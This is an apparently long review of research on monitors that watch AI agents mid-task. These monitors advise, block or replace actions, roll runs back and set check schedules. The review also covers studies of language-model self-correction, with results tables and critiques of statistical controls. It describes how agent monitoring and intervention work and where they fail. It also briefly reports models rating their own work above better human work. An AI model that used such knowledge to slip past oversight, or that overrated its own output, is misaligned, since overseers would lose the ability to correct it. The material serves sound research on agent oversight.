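For Qwen-3-8B and GLM-4.7, rollback spoiled about as many successes as rerunning the agent would have. These estimates, from a few hundred runs, suggest that rollback clearly disrupted only one of the three agents, although a smaller analysis in the same paper implies only about half as much chance variation for Qwen-3-8B. Similarly, in the PAUSE experiments, resuming successful runs without a plan caused as many regressions as resuming them with a strong one.

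A proper control restores the run to the point of intervention and lets the agent continue without a message. Several continuations of each kind are better than one because they show how likely the agent was to succeed with and without the message. Xiao and colleagues instead removed most of the randomness by having their agent always choose the most probable next word. They split each ALFWorld run into two continuations from an identical state. A quarter of the way through, they showed the agent an observation from two actions earlier. In one continuation, the program then issued an extra "look" command and gave the agent the current observation.

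When the agent's information had been correct all along, an immediate refresh rescued 2 of 106 runs and spoiled 6. When the information was outdated, the refresh rescued 17 and spoiled 10. The net gain of 6.6 points in the outdated case could be chance, and it doesn't show that the refresh changed the outcomes of 27 runs.

On a separate set of tasks, Xiao and colleagues also ran a version in which the program issued the command but hid the result from the agent. This version rescued eight of the ten runs that the full refresh rescued, so most of the rescues didn't depend on the information the refresh was meant to supply. An agent that always picks the most probable word will repeat a failed run exactly, and almost any change to its context gives it another chance. Some changes worked better than others. Asking the agent to replan gained only 1.5 points, against 13.4 for the full refresh.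 Still, an experiment meant to show the value of a message's content needs a control message without that content, as well as a control with no message.

Sawarni, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Intervene*, randomised within runs, so they didn't need to restore them. Each time an agent proposed a tool call, the program chose at random, with even odds, whether to carry it out directly or first send it to a reviewer, GPT-6 Luna. The reviewer could approve the call, replace it, or ask the customer for more information. Chance variation affects reviewed and unreviewed calls alike, so a large enough difference between them reflects the review.

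On customer-service tasks, reviewing either the calls that looked up data or the calls that changed it made a small agent, GPT-5 nano, more successful. The benefit was clear for cancelling orders but uncertain for changing payments. For Claude Haiku 5.5, reviewing lookups made almost no difference on average, though it helped with calls that fetched account details. On a second benchmark, which simulates a phone, reviewing the calls GPT-5 nano used to construct timestamps raised its score by 6.9 points (95% interval 1.2 to 12.6). Sawarni and colleagues examined 49 overlapping groups of calls on this benchmark without correcting for the number of comparisons, so a few of the apparent effects are probably due to chance.

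Review produced gains here but losses with the 0.6-billion-parameter critic, probably because this reviewer was a capable model that could supply a better action. The randomised design can't give separate counts of rescues and disruptions, since each call is either reviewed or not, but the average effect is enough for deciding which calls to review.

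## When to intervene, and by what means

Anyone who uses a monitor has to decide whether to intervene in a run, at which step, and with what kind of message. A monitor can get one of these right and another wrong. The critic in *The Intervention Paradox*, for instance, predicted failures accurately, but its interventions rarely helped.

Most monitors use a trigger, a rule for when to check a run or send a message. The trigger can be based on a fixed interval, a pattern in the agent's behaviour, a sign that the agent is unsure, or a schedule that adapts to what earlier checks found.

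### Checking at fixed intervals

SWE-PRM, a 2025 monitor for coding agents, has a language model review the run every five steps for common inefficiencies, such as redundant exploration, loops and failure to stop. SICA's overseer also works at intervals, and it was expensive in the PAUSE experiments.

The weakness of a fixed interval is that the timing of the checks does not depend on what the agent is doing. Liu and colleagues describe a run in which the adviser told the agent after step 5 to keep looking for the faulty code. At step 10 the agent opened the right place, but the adviser did not recognise this and recommended more searching. The adviser suggested an edit after step 15, but by then the agent had decided to finish, and it submitted its work with the bug still there.

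Meta uses a monitor of this type on its own programmers' coding agents (Nanda, Khan and colleagues, 2026, *Wink*). The monitor reviews a run in the background every few steps, so nobody has to wait, and adds guidance to the agent's context when the review is ready. It looks for departures from the user's instructions, loops and repeated tool failures. At least one of these problems occurred in 29% of about 43,000 recorded runs.

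The paper reports that agents recovered in 91% of the runs that received one intervention. A run counted as recovered if a language model read the 15 steps after the intervention and found that the agent had made progress and the problem had not recurred. Recovered runs did not necessarily complete the task, and some agents would have stopped misbehaving without the intervention.

Two comparisons on live traffic are more informative. In the first, the monitor checked all the selected runs but sent guidance in only some of them. It found misbehaviour in 15.1% of checks where it could send guidance and 18.6% where it couldn't. In the second, which lasted 15 days, guidance lowered the share of failed tool calls from 5.29% to 5.07%, tokens per session by 5.3%, and the number of times engineers had to step in by 4.2%. These effects are small, and neither comparison measured whether the resulting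 code was correct. Nanda and colleagues also noticed that guidance sometimes arrived after the agent had recovered, which is a drawback of reviewing in the background.

Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) began *Cadence* by asking how often to check on an agent. They had GPT-5.2 advise a GPT-5-mini agent every 3, 5, 9 or 15 steps on the 300 tasks of SWE-bench Lite. Of the 155 tasks the agent had failed alone, it solved 23.9% with checks every 3 steps and 14.2% with checks every 15. Of the 145 it had solved alone, it still solved at least 88.3% at every interval.

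The paper concludes that no single interval suits all runs, but its figures support a narrower conclusion. Frequent checks helped the failing group and did no obvious harm to the healthy one, so the main reason to check healthy runs less often was to save tokens. Healthy runs used 0.30 million tokens per task at the longest interval and 0.45 million at the shortest.

### Rules that look for trouble

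LivePlan checks every step but calls an adviser only when a fixed rule detects a problem. Before each proposed action runs, a program tentatively adds it to two records. One is a graph whose nodes are the agent's thoughts and actions and whose arrows show their order. The other is the sequence of phases the agent has gone through: finding the code, reproducing the bug, editing, and validating the edit. An arrow back to an earlier node shows a repeated action, and a repeated cycle shows that the agent is stuck in a loop. A missing phase shows that the agent has skipped part of the job.

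The program treats ten such patterns as problems. If the agent skips a phase or gets stuck in a loop, the program blocks the action and returns advice, up to five times in a row. For milder problems, such as seven consecutive steps in the same phase, it lets the action run and adds the advice afterwards. It calls the adviser model at most once every five steps and sends a prewritten message in between.

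The seven-step limit comes from unaided runs, where the longest stretch in one phase averaged 5.6 steps in successful runs and 7.6 in failed ones. These averages are close, so the limit will trigger in some runs that would have succeeded without help. On SWE-Bench Pro, LivePlan consulted its adviser in 83% to 94% of runs, so its rules mostly determine when to intervene rather than whether to.

Liu and colleagues compared LivePlan with a version that dropped the rules and consulted the same adviser every five steps. LivePlan's success rate was 2.3 to 5.3 percentage points higher. The table counts the tasks whose outcome differed from the unaided run.

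| Agent | Rescued, every five steps | Spoiled, every five steps | Rescued, LivePlan | Spoiled, LivePlan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 35 | 16 | 33 | 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 42 | 11 | 38 | 2 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 22 | 17 | 21 | 7 |

The two versions rescued similar numbers of runs, but LivePlan did better because it turned fewer successes into failures. Two unaided runs gave different outcomes on 12% to 20% of these tasks, so running the agent again without help would probably turn about 15 to 25 successes into failures. The regular checks lost about that many or fewer, so they may not have caused those failures. LivePlan lost far fewer, perhaps because its advice made uncertain successes more dependable.

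Liu and colleagues also repeated the analysis using only tasks on which both unaided runs had the same outcome. LivePlan's gains over the unaided agents fell from 12.3, 15.2 and 5.5 points on the full set to 7.2, 9.9 and 3.4. They take the remaining gains as evidence that the improvement isn't due to chance, but each gain is more than a third smaller, so part of the original gain may have been luck. However, the restriction also removes borderline tasks, where advice should help most.

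Rules about the order of actions can't detect a mistake when the agent acts in the expected order. When Wang, Ye and colleagues ran LivePlan on SWE-bench Lite, the agent failed 152 of the 300 tasks, and in 35 of those failures no rule fired. The agent went through the expected phases but changed the wrong part of the code, wrote faulty logic, or fixed only part of the bug. Finding such mistakes requires a monitor that can evaluate the code itself.

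### An adaptive schedule

Cadence uses a language model for every check and varies the time between checks. It works as follows:

1. The first check comes at step 5. The monitor receives the bug report, its own earlier advice, the steps since the last check, and the action the agent is about to take.
2. If the run is on track or has only minor faults, the monitor lets the action run and adds advice for later steps. The interval before the next check grows by two steps, up to a maximum of 20.
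3. If the agent is stuck, or if the action would make things worse, the monitor discards the action and has the agent choose again with new guidance. The interval returns to five steps.

A healthy run would have checks at steps 5, 12 and 21. If the monitor replaced the action at step 21, the next check would come at step 26. The monitor must send a message at every check.

In the main experiment, Gemini 2.5 Flash was the agent and GPT-5.2, a stronger model, was the monitor. Both ran in two agent programs: mini-swe-agent, where the agent does everything through shell commands, and Moatless, which provides 11 structured tools. The token counts are in millions per task and include both models.

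| Monitor | mini-swe-agent: solved | Tokens | Moatless: solved | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.0% | 1.42 | 24.0% | 0.32 |
| Every 3 steps | 33.3% | 2.38 | 33.0% | 0.48 |
| Every 5 steps | 34.0% | 1.75 | 30.7% | 0.39 |
| Every 7 steps | 26.3% | 1.33 | 31.0% | 0.42 |
| Rules with prewritten messages | 24.0% | 1.37 | 25.7% | 0.46 |
| LivePlan | 26.7% | 1.47 | 35.3% | 0.51 |
| Cadence | 42.3% | 1.03 | 39.7% | 0.48 |

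Cadence solved the most tasks in both programs. Its lead over every other method was statistically significant, except over LivePlan in Moatless (*p* = 0.12). LivePlan did much better with structured tools, which its rules can classify by purpose more easily than free-form shell commands.

The adaptive schedule doesn't explain most of this success. Wang, Ye and colleagues tested a version of Cadence in mini-swe-agent that still chose between advising and replacing but checked at fixed intervals. Success was 45.7% with checks every three steps, 42.0% every five and 33.3% every seven. The three-step version solved slightly more tasks than Cadence, though the difference could be chance (*p* = 0.24). The adaptive schedule did save tokens, since checking every three or five steps used 15% to 17% more. Checking every seven steps used about as many tokens as Cadence, but its success rate was 9 points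 lower, so the adaptive schedule does seem to solve more tasks with the same number of tokens.

Letting the monitor replace an action made a larger difference. With the adaptive schedule, the success rate was 35.0% when the monitor could only advise, 38.0% when it always replaced the action, and 42.3% when it could choose. Ordinary checks every five steps achieved 34.0%, close to the advice-only rate.

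Success also depended on the settings, dropping to 37.0% when the interval grew by four steps instead of two in healthy runs. Each version ran only once on each task, so some of these differences may be noise.

Stronger agents gained less. In mini-swe-agent, Qwen3-Coder-480B's score rose from 37.7% to 52.7%, while GPT-5-mini's rose from 48.3% to 53.0%, or 14 more tasks. Wang, Ye and colleagues point out that GPT-5-mini finished in fewer steps and so had fewer checks. The smaller gap in ability between agent and monitor is an equally plausible reason, because the adviser's ability strongly affected the results with PAUSE. The paper doesn't report how many tasks GPT-5.2 solves alone, so we can't tell whether using GPT-5.2 to monitor a weaker agent is better than giving it the whole job.

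There is also limited room for better timing to improve these results. The researchers examined 284 failures with Cadence. In 23 of them, all in Moatless, the run ended before the first check. In another 141, the monitor checked the run but misdiagnosed the problem or gave poor advice.

### Whether uncertainty shows where help will work

A language model assigns a probability to each word it writes, and these probabilities indicate how uncertain it is. Many monitors intervene when uncertainty is high. To test this, Li and colleagues took 1,864 runs and intervened after every step except the last in each run, using each of four mechanisms in turn: the agent's own reflection, a critic, a stronger model's next action, and a memory-based adviser. They let the agent finish after each intervention, which produced about 82,000 continuations. The agents were two open models, Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3.6-35B,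 working on AppWorld, ALFWorld and WebShop.

For a message of kind *m* inserted after step *t*, the effect is

Δₘ(*t*) = (score with the message) − (score of the original run).

A run that already has the full score can only stay the same or get worse. On AppWorld, intervening at a random step of successful runs lowered the score with every mechanism, by up to 0.14 for Gemma and 0.32 for Qwen on a scale from 0 to 1.

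Uncertainty identified failing runs moderately well. A classifier that combined 14 measures of it reached an AUROC of 0.73 for Gemma and 0.71 for Qwen. But the measures that were better at identifying failing runs were not better at finding the best step at which to send a message. Across the 14 measures, the correlation between performance on the two tasks was −0.12 for Gemma and −0.41 for Qwen.

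The most consistent guide to the best step for intervening was the probability that the model assigned to "true" when asked whether its latest step was correct. Even this was a weak guide, since within a typical failed run its ranking of the steps had a correlation of only 0.15 with how much memory-based advice helped at each one. The same probability was among the worst measures for detecting failure in Gemma, and for Qwen it was worse than guessing.

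Finding the agent's first mistake didn't show when to intervene either. In runs that could be rescued, the first step judged incorrect in hindsight usually came in the last third of the run, but messages helped most in the middle. Messages also helped less after steps judged incorrect than after steps judged correct. A monitor that waits for a visible error may therefore miss the best time to intervene.

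The best step for intervening also varied by mechanism, so a good step for a critique may be a poor one for a reflection. Correlations between mechanisms were moderate for which runs could be rescued (0.17 to 0.66) but very weak for where to intervene in them (0.02 to 0.19).

### A learned policy with a limit on harm

Li and colleagues used these results to train a monitor called VoS, for "value of steering". It estimates the expected effect of a message at each step,

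*V*ₘ(*t*) = E[Δₘ(*t*) | *u*],

where *u* stands for the uncertainty scores available to the monitor. During a live run, VoS intervenes at the first step, from step 3 onwards, where the estimate reaches a threshold θ. In another version it waits until the run has finished, finds the step with the highest estimate and, if this reaches θ, rolls back to that step.

The threshold, θ, limits how many successful runs VoS interrupts. Suppose there are 100 successful training runs and the limit, α, is 10%. The researchers take the highest estimate from each run and set θ so that only ten of the 100 peaks reach it. On similar new runs, VoS should then interrupt about 10% of the successes. Even if every interruption ruined a run, the disruption rate *d* from the previous section would be only about 10%. The limit is calibrated on the training runs, so it may not hold if new runs differ from them. Li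 and colleagues considered 5%, 10%, 20% and 30% for α and chose the value that worked best in training.

VoS improved on the unaided agent in all 12 combinations of benchmark, agent and version, by 7.8 points on average. Much of that average comes from Qwen on ALFWorld, where the success rate rose by 18.6 points in the live version and 25.9 with rollback. The average over the other ten combinations is 4.9 points. Letting VoS interrupt any number of good runs reduced the gain in nine of the 12 combinations. Intervening once in every AppWorld run lowered Qwen's score by 9.9 points.

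To control for chance variation, Li and colleagues restarted runs from the same steps without a message and subtracted the resulting change from the gains. The table shows the gains before and after this subtraction.

| Benchmark and agent | Live: total gain | Live: gain from the message | Rollback: total gain | Rollback: gain from the message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AppWorld, Gemma | 4.6 | 5.1 | 4.4 | 5.2 |
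| AppWorld, Qwen | 1.1 | −0.1 | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| ALFWorld, Gemma | 8.1 | 4.9 | 10.7 | 5.0 |
| ALFWorld, Qwen | 18.6 | 15.7 | 25.9 | 17.3 |

The messages themselves clearly helped in most of these cases. With rollback on ALFWorld, however, a third to a half of the gain came from running part of the task again. A monitor trained only to choose good places to restart without a message added 4.6 points on ALFWorld with Gemma and 9.4 with Qwen.

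Training the monitor on the measured effects of intervening, as VoS does, was important with rollback but made less difference in live use. With rollback on AppWorld, Gemma solved 69.0% of tasks alone, 69.3% with a monitor trained to predict failure, and 73.4% with VoS. In live use, it solved 72.5% with the failure predictor and 73.6% with VoS. Producing VoS's training data takes a lot of computation because it requires rerunning the agent from every step, and Li and colleagues did this separately for each benchmark, agent and kind of message.

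VoS always uses the memory-based adviser. Letting VoS choose among the four mechanisms at each step didn't consistently improve results, and on AppWorld with rollback the gain fell from 4.5 to 3.5 points. Li and colleagues didn't test giving agents the adviser's prepared note on common failures at the start, so it isn't clear how much of the gain required a mid-run message.

Waiting until a run ends may sometimes work better than intervening when the agent becomes uncertain. *Last Step Matters* (2026) compares two methods. The first makes the agent reflect when its confidence drops during the run. The second lets the agent finish, then restarts the task if its final confidence is low and tells it that its first answer was probably wrong. Restarting was more accurate for a comparable number of steps, with two models on three benchmarks. However, the methods differ in more than timing, because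 only the second gives the agent a complete new attempt.

A single test can also overstate how well learned triggers work. *TransHarness* (2026) tested a set of learned triggers and diagnostic messages three times on the same 113 coding tasks. The gain was 6.2 points in the first test, 3.5 in the second and 0 in the third. Over all three tests, the interventions rescued 44 attempts and spoiled 33, and the 95% interval for the average gain runs from −2.4 to 8.8 points.

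### Correcting an action before it runs

When an action can't be undone, such as deleting a database or sending an email, the monitor has to intervene before the agent carries it out, because later advice may be useless. LivePlan and Cadence can both do this. In one Cadence run, the agent had to fix how the web framework Django deletes a record. It changed the standard deletion routine, but the records in question go through a separate, faster one. The monitor blocked the agent from submitting this fix and directed it to the faster routine, and the second fix worked.

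A program can also compare several possible actions before any of them runs. In *SWE-Shepherd* (2026), a small model trained on earlier coding runs scores the candidates to steer the agent towards the more promising ones, so the agent doesn't have to interpret any advice.

A third option is to review the whole plan. In *PreFlect*, Wang, Cao and colleagues (2026) argue that reflection usually comes too late, after a mistake has used up steps, filled the context with failed attempts or caused permanent damage. Before the agent is used, their method has a language model compare successful and failed attempts at the same training questions and list the planning errors. After some manual editing, three errors remained: failing to check every condition in the question, choosing an unsuitable tool, and reading sources too superficially. During a task, a reviewer compares each new plan with this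 list and revises the plan before the agent acts on it. If the agent gets stuck, it writes another plan, which is reviewed in the same way.

With GPT-4.1 on the 165 GAIA validation tasks, success rose from 46.1% to 58.2%, and the total cost rose from $46 to $54. Reflexion and Self-Refine, which reflect on work already done, both reached 49.7%. Success fell to 50.3% when the reviewer worked without its list of errors, and to 51.5% without replanning during the run. Reviewing the initial plan therefore accounts for at most about half of the improvement, and the full result also required new plans based on what the agent had found. In the paper's main example, the agent spends 14 steps on dead links before it turns to an internet archive under a revised plan.

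These results don't test the argument about permanent damage, because a failed web search on GAIA does no lasting harm. The reviewer also found serious faults in 74% of the plans it checked. That may be acceptable when revising a plan takes little effort, but a monitor that blocked three-quarters of an agent's actions would be hard to use. The GHOST experiments provide more direct evidence about irreversible actions, because their software check created any missing backup before allowing a deletion.

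Forcing an action is riskier than blocking one in that the agent can't correct the monitor's mistake, whereas a blocked agent can still choose something sensible. *Harness-R1* (2026) describes an experiment in which Gemini-3.5-Flash read records of failed ALFWorld runs and wrote changes to the program around the agent. The agent's success rate fell from 41.6% to 35.4%. Of 39 usable changes, 21 made results worse and 12 made them better. The worst change reduced successes on a batch of ten tasks from seven to none. It forced certain actions based on a rough guess about the agent's progress, which made the agent put down the first object too early in tasks with two objects. The agent had previously made these decisions correctly.

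### When more guidance makes things worse

Giving an agent a more detailed plan at the start can help, but too many steps can lower its success rate. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Harnesses for Inference-Time Alignment over Execution Trajectories*, tested this on Terminal-Bench. One model divided each task into between one and ten steps, and another, GLM-5, received these steps in its initial prompt and carried out the task. The pass rate rose as the number of steps increased to six, then fell. The exact peak is uncertain because GLM-5 attempted each of the 32 tasks only once at each number of steps, so a single task changes the pass rate by about three percentage points.

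The paper's mathematical model explains why guidance can work in either direction. Suppose guidance makes some continuations of a run more likely and others less likely. Let *G* be the average factor by which it multiplies the chance of continuations that can still succeed, and *B* the factor for those that can't. Then

(odds of staying on course with guidance) = (odds without guidance) × *G*/*B*.

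If an agent has a 50% chance of staying on course, guidance that favours good continuations by two to one raises that chance to 67%, and guidance that favours bad ones by the same ratio lowers it to 33%. Making the guidance stronger moves *G*/*B* further from 1 in the same direction. This result follows almost directly from the definitions of *G* and *B*, and it can't be used to determine in advance whether guidance will favour good or bad continuations.

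An experiment on describing charts gives an example of the harmful kind. The model saw only part of the data behind each chart and received up to ten rules. With general rules about how to analyse a chart, the share of answers containing unsupported claims rose from about 20% with no rules to nearly 90%. With rules about respecting the limits of what the model could see, the share stayed near 35%. The two conditions are identical when there are no rules, so the difference between 20% and 35% at that point must be noise, but the rise to 90% is much too large to be noise. The general rules probably encouraged the model to supply details it had no evidence for.

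Wang, Li and colleagues suggest guiding only the beginning of a task. On one Terminal-Bench task, an agent given the first three steps of a ten-step plan succeeded, while an agent given all ten kept revising intermediate decisions and never finished. This is a single case, and the agents received all their guidance before the run, but it is a reason to test a monitor that stops sending advice once the agent is on course. Cadence doesn't have this option because it sends a message at every check.

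## Self-correction without outside feedback

Having an agent monitor itself takes the least compute, because the agent has already read the whole run and no second model is needed. In strict self-correction, which Huang and colleagues call "intrinsic", the agent gets no help from test results, from people or other models, or from a program that uses the correct answer to determine when to stop.

### Finding, locating and repairing an error

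Suppose a model has to multiply 17 by 24 and writes:

1. 17 × 20 = 340
2. 17 × 4 = 78
3. 340 + 78 = 418

Step 2 should give 17 × 4 = 68, not 78, which makes the answer 408. To correct this without feedback, the model has to detect the error, trace it to step 2, and redo the multiplication. Redoing the multiplication is easy, and a model told that step 2 is wrong will probably reach 408. But a model told only to check its work may add 340 and 78 again, get 418 again, and report no error because it didn't find the mistake in step 2.

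Self-correction requires all three abilities, so their success rates multiply. A model that detects half of its wrong answers, traces half of those to the right step, and repairs 90% of what it traces will correct about 23% of its wrong answers. If it started with 80 right answers out of 100, it would gain four or five. It would lose about as many if it changed 6% of its right answers to wrong ones, so a model that is usually right benefits only if it rarely mistakes a right answer for a wrong one.

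### The experiments of 2023

Huang and colleagues tested self-correction on question sets where earlier papers had reported large gains. The model answered a question, reviewed its answer, and used the review to answer again, for up to two rounds. For the results in the last column of the table, a program that had the correct answers stopped the process as soon as the model was right. CommonSenseQA is a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge.

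| Model and questions | First answer | After one review | After two reviews | With the known answer deciding when to stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9% | 75.1% | 74.7% | 84.3% |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8% | 38.1% | 41.8% | 89.7% |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5% | 91.5% | 89.0% | 97.5% |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0% | 79.5% | 80.0% | 85.5% |

Without the known answers, accuracy fell in every row. On GSM8K, GPT-3.5 usually kept its answer, but when a change affected correctness, it more often made a right answer wrong than a wrong answer right. On CommonSenseQA, the wrong options tend to sound relevant, and a request to look for problems may have pushed the model towards one of them. Llama 2 lost 18.5 points on GSM8K after one review when the request used the default wording, but only 4 when it used a milder one. None of the three wordings Huang and colleagues tried raised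 the accuracy of either model tested with them.

The last column looks like successful self-correction, and Huang and colleagues trace the earlier gains of Reflexion to the same use of known answers. Guessing alone could produce a similar gain under such a rule. GPT-3.5 initially got 24.2% of the CommonSenseQA questions wrong. Each question has five options, so a program that told the model when it was wrong and gave it two guesses among the other four would correct about half of those errors by chance, raising the score to 87.9%, close to the 89.7% in the table.

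Gains from generating more answers can also be mistaken for gains from self-correction. In a related experiment, three copies of GPT-3.5 criticised one another's solutions to GSM8K problems and revised them. Accuracy was 83.0% after nine responses, compared with 76.7% for a single answer. A majority vote over nine independent answers reached 88.2%.

These results don't show which of the three abilities was missing. In *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023) tested the abilities separately. They collected 2,186 step-by-step solutions by PaLM 2, a Google model, to five kinds of puzzle, such as sorting words alphabetically and matching brackets. They then recorded the location of the first mistake, if any, in each solution. For four of the five kinds of puzzle, people with no special expertise marked the mistakes and agreed with each other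 almost perfectly.

The models did much worse. GPT-4, the best of five, correctly located the mistake, or correctly reported that there was none, in 52.9% of cases when it judged each step separately and 39.8% when it read the whole solution at once. But across the models, checking step by step produced more false alarms in solutions without mistakes, as one would expect, since a small risk of a false alarm at each step adds up over a long solution.

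To test repair by oracle-guided rollback, a program deleted the first mistaken step and everything after it, then had PaLM 2 write a different step and finish the solution. For comparison, the program also did this from a randomly chosen location.

| Puzzle | Wrong answers rescued, true location | Wrong answers rescued, random location | Right answers spoiled, true location | Right answers spoiled, random location |
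|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word sorting | 23.5% | 11.8% | 11.1% | 15.6% |
| Tracking shuffled objects | 43.9% | 20.4% | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| Logical deduction | 36.9% | 21.6% | 11.4% | 13.3% |
| Multi-step arithmetic | 18.0% | 10.6% | 0% | 8.9% |
| Matching brackets | 18.1% | 5.2% | 6.8% | 15.9% |

(A solution can contain a mistake and still reach the right answer, which is why the program had right answers to spoil.)

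Given an error's true location, the model corrected roughly two to three times as many answers as it did with a guessed location, so locating errors was clearly a bottleneck. But the paper's title overstates how well the model repairs errors. Even with the exact location, more than half of the wrong answers stayed wrong on every type of puzzle, and more than four-fifths did on arithmetic and brackets.

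Correction, like a monitor's interventions, helps more when the model would otherwise be wrong more often. Tyen and colleagues calculate that if correction fixed wrong answers and spoiled right ones at the rates found for the shuffled-objects puzzle, it would raise an accuracy of 50% to 68.6% but lower an accuracy of 99% to 92.8%. The spoiling rates are rough, because they come from at most 88 right answers per puzzle, and usually 45.

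### Information that arrives with the request to revise

A second draft can be better than the first even if the model found no errors, because the request to revise may contain an instruction that the original request left out. *Self-Refine* reported that revision raised the score from 44.0% to 67.0% on a writing task that requires a text to cover every concept on a list. The improvement came from an instruction that belonged in the first prompt. Huang and colleagues noticed that the feedback prompt described the requirement more fully than the first prompt did. When they put the fuller description in the first prompt, the first draft scored 81.8%, and revision lowered the score to 75.1%.

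*Moral Self-correction is Not An Innate Capability in Language Models* (Liu, Qi and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar effect with social stereotypes. An instruction not to rely on bias, repeated over five rounds, raised Mistral-7B's share of unbiased answers to questions about age from 58.6% to 87.0%. The model also revised texts to make them less toxic. When shown two versions from the same series of revisions, it identified the less toxic one less often than its revisions had succeeded in reducing toxicity. So this small model could improve its text without reliably recognising the improvement. It was probably following the instruction rather than diagnosing its own output.

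The same issue affects *RefineBench* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025), the largest recent comparison of revision with and without feedback. It tested 34 models on 1,000 problems from 11 fields, including law, mathematics and the humanities. Each problem has a checklist of about ten yes-or-no items, and a response passes only if another model, GPT-4.1, answers yes to all of them. Each model could produce up to five versions. In one condition, it received no feedback and decided when to stop. In the other, it received the checklist items that its last version had failed.

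Without feedback, the models' pass rates changed by −2.5 to +2.6 points from the first version to the fifth. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, went from 29.5% to 31.3%. With feedback, Claude Opus 4.1 went from 18.7% to 81.7% on its second version, 94.3% on its third and 98.4% on its fifth.

The feedback came from the same checklist that determined the score, which makes it oracle feedback. For most of the problems, language models wrote the checklist from a reference answer and the researchers then edited it, so an item can contain part of that answer. When it does, the model need only add what the item names. A reviewer without the answer key couldn't give this kind of feedback. The 98.4% therefore shows that Claude could carry out very specific requests, but it is weak evidence of how Claude would respond to an ordinary critique.

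In another condition, Lee and colleagues gave two models the complete checklist when asking for a revision, but did not tell them which items they had failed. This helps separate the effect of having the checklist from the effect of knowing the failures.

| Version of the response | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|
| First | 29.5% | 4.7% |
| Fifth, no feedback | 31.3% | 4.6% |
| Fifth, with the complete checklist | 75.8% | 48.2% |
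| Fifth, with the failed items | 94.7% | 69.7% |

For both models, the checklist alone accounts for at least two-thirds of the difference between no feedback and full feedback. Lee and colleagues conclude that models can refine their work but struggle to identify what needs fixing. The result could also mean that the models didn't know what the graders wanted, which they couldn't have learned by rereading their drafts. Giving the models the checklist with the original problem would test this, but the paper does not report such a condition. If first drafts then passed as often as the revised ones did, the checklist's effect would be a reason to give the criteria at the start rather than evidence about self-correction.

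The changes were small on average but differed between some fields. On law problems, revision without feedback raised Claude Opus 4.1's score by 7.8 points and Gemini 2.5 Pro's by 5.0. In science and mathematics, most models gained or lost very little.

### The blind spot for a model's own errors

Missing requirements can't explain why a model overlooks a plain mistake in arithmetic. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, tested whether it matters who appears to have made the mistake. He took a wrong statement, such as "The answer is 3" in response to 1 + 1, and placed it either in the user's message or at the beginning of the model's own reply. The model then continued. Tsui calls the difference between the two conditions the self-correction blind spot and measures it as

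blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's reply) / (accuracy with the error in the user's message).

A model that recovers from 50% of errors in the user's message but only 20% of the same errors in its own reply has a blind spot of 60%. Across 14 models without special training in step-by-step reasoning, the average blind spot was 64.5%. These models could evidently repair many of the errors, since they did so when the errors were in the user's message, but they failed to start correcting them in their own replies.

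Adding "Wait" after the error often prompted the models to correct themselves and reduced the average blind spot by 89.3%. With its reasoning mode off, Qwen3-14B reached the right answer in 86.8% of cases when "Wait" was added, compared with 11.7% without it.

There are two reasons to expect weaker results in practice. First, every test item contained an error, so it was always appropriate to add "Wait". Someone who adds it to every answer will also add it to right ones, and Huang and colleagues found that models sometimes change right answers to wrong ones when asked to review them. Second, the errors were planted. When Tsui instead took errors that models had made themselves and left uncorrected, and presented them as the user's, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8%. They may have had the knowledge to fix more, but the result suggests that changing the apparent author won't lead models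 to correct most real mistakes. Similarly, in the PAUSE experiments, neither a prompt to reconsider nor a plan from a separate copy of the agent's model rescued many runs.

Tsui attributes the blind spot mainly to training data. At least half of the examples in the usual instruction-following datasets contain no word, such as "wait" or "however", that might introduce a correction. The typical example has 30 such words in one dataset generated by reasoning models and 170 in another. Further training on 5,306 examples from a dataset generated by a reasoning model cut the blind spot of a small Llama model by 76%, even though the tests were mostly mathematical and almost none of the examples were.

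In two small models, Tsui also found a pattern of internal activity that differs depending on whether the error is in the user's message or the model's reply. Shifting the activity towards the pattern for user messages led to more corrections. "Wait" hardly changed this pattern, so it seems to work in some other way. *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026) argues that methods for improving self-correction still rest on an unanswered question: why writing an error makes a model less able to detect it.

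Much stronger models show signs of a related problem. Epoch AI, a research group, has tested models on tasks from its own work, such as graphic design and planning research projects, judging the results by the standards it applies to its staff (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of six recent models met those standards. On research tasks, the models tended to stay with their first attempt, and they rated their own output above better human work. This was not a controlled test of self-correction, but a model that overrates its own draft is less likely to revise it and may simply approve it when asked for a review.

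### Checks within a single answer

The evidence so far concerns models that review a finished answer. Reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before they answer, can abandon a mistaken approach while still working on the problem. This is self-correction in the strict sense because the model gets no outside feedback. Tsui found that these models' blind spot was small and sometimes negative, meaning that they sometimes recovered more often from errors in their own text than from errors in the user's.

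It may also explain why reasoning models gain so little from a further review. Lee and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1 used 69.7% fewer reasoning tokens on *RefineBench* after the first version, and that phrases associated with checking became much rarer. In one example, the model tried several approaches to a probability problem in its first version, but by the third it mainly confirmed that its solution was consistent. If a model has already made the checks it is capable of, asking again adds nothing. A flat score over five versions therefore shows only that a model doesn't correct itself any further after it has answered, not that it can't correct itself.

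A separate review can still help somewhat with newer models. *ATLAS* (Qin, Cao and Xie, 2026) applied the *Self-Refine* procedure to Claude Sonnet 4.6 in two versions. In one, the model criticised its draft and stopped as soon as it judged the draft correct. In the other, it was told to be sceptical and to produce at least two revised drafts before accepting one. The test sets were HLE-Verified (a checked version of Humanity's Last Exam), LiveCodeBench (programming problems), GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science questions) and BabyVision (visual puzzles).

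| Benchmark | Questions | Single answer | Revise until satisfied | At least two revisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLE-Verified | 100 | 48.0% | 53.0% | 58.0% |
| LiveCodeBench | 175 | 77.1% | 80.6% | 82.3% |
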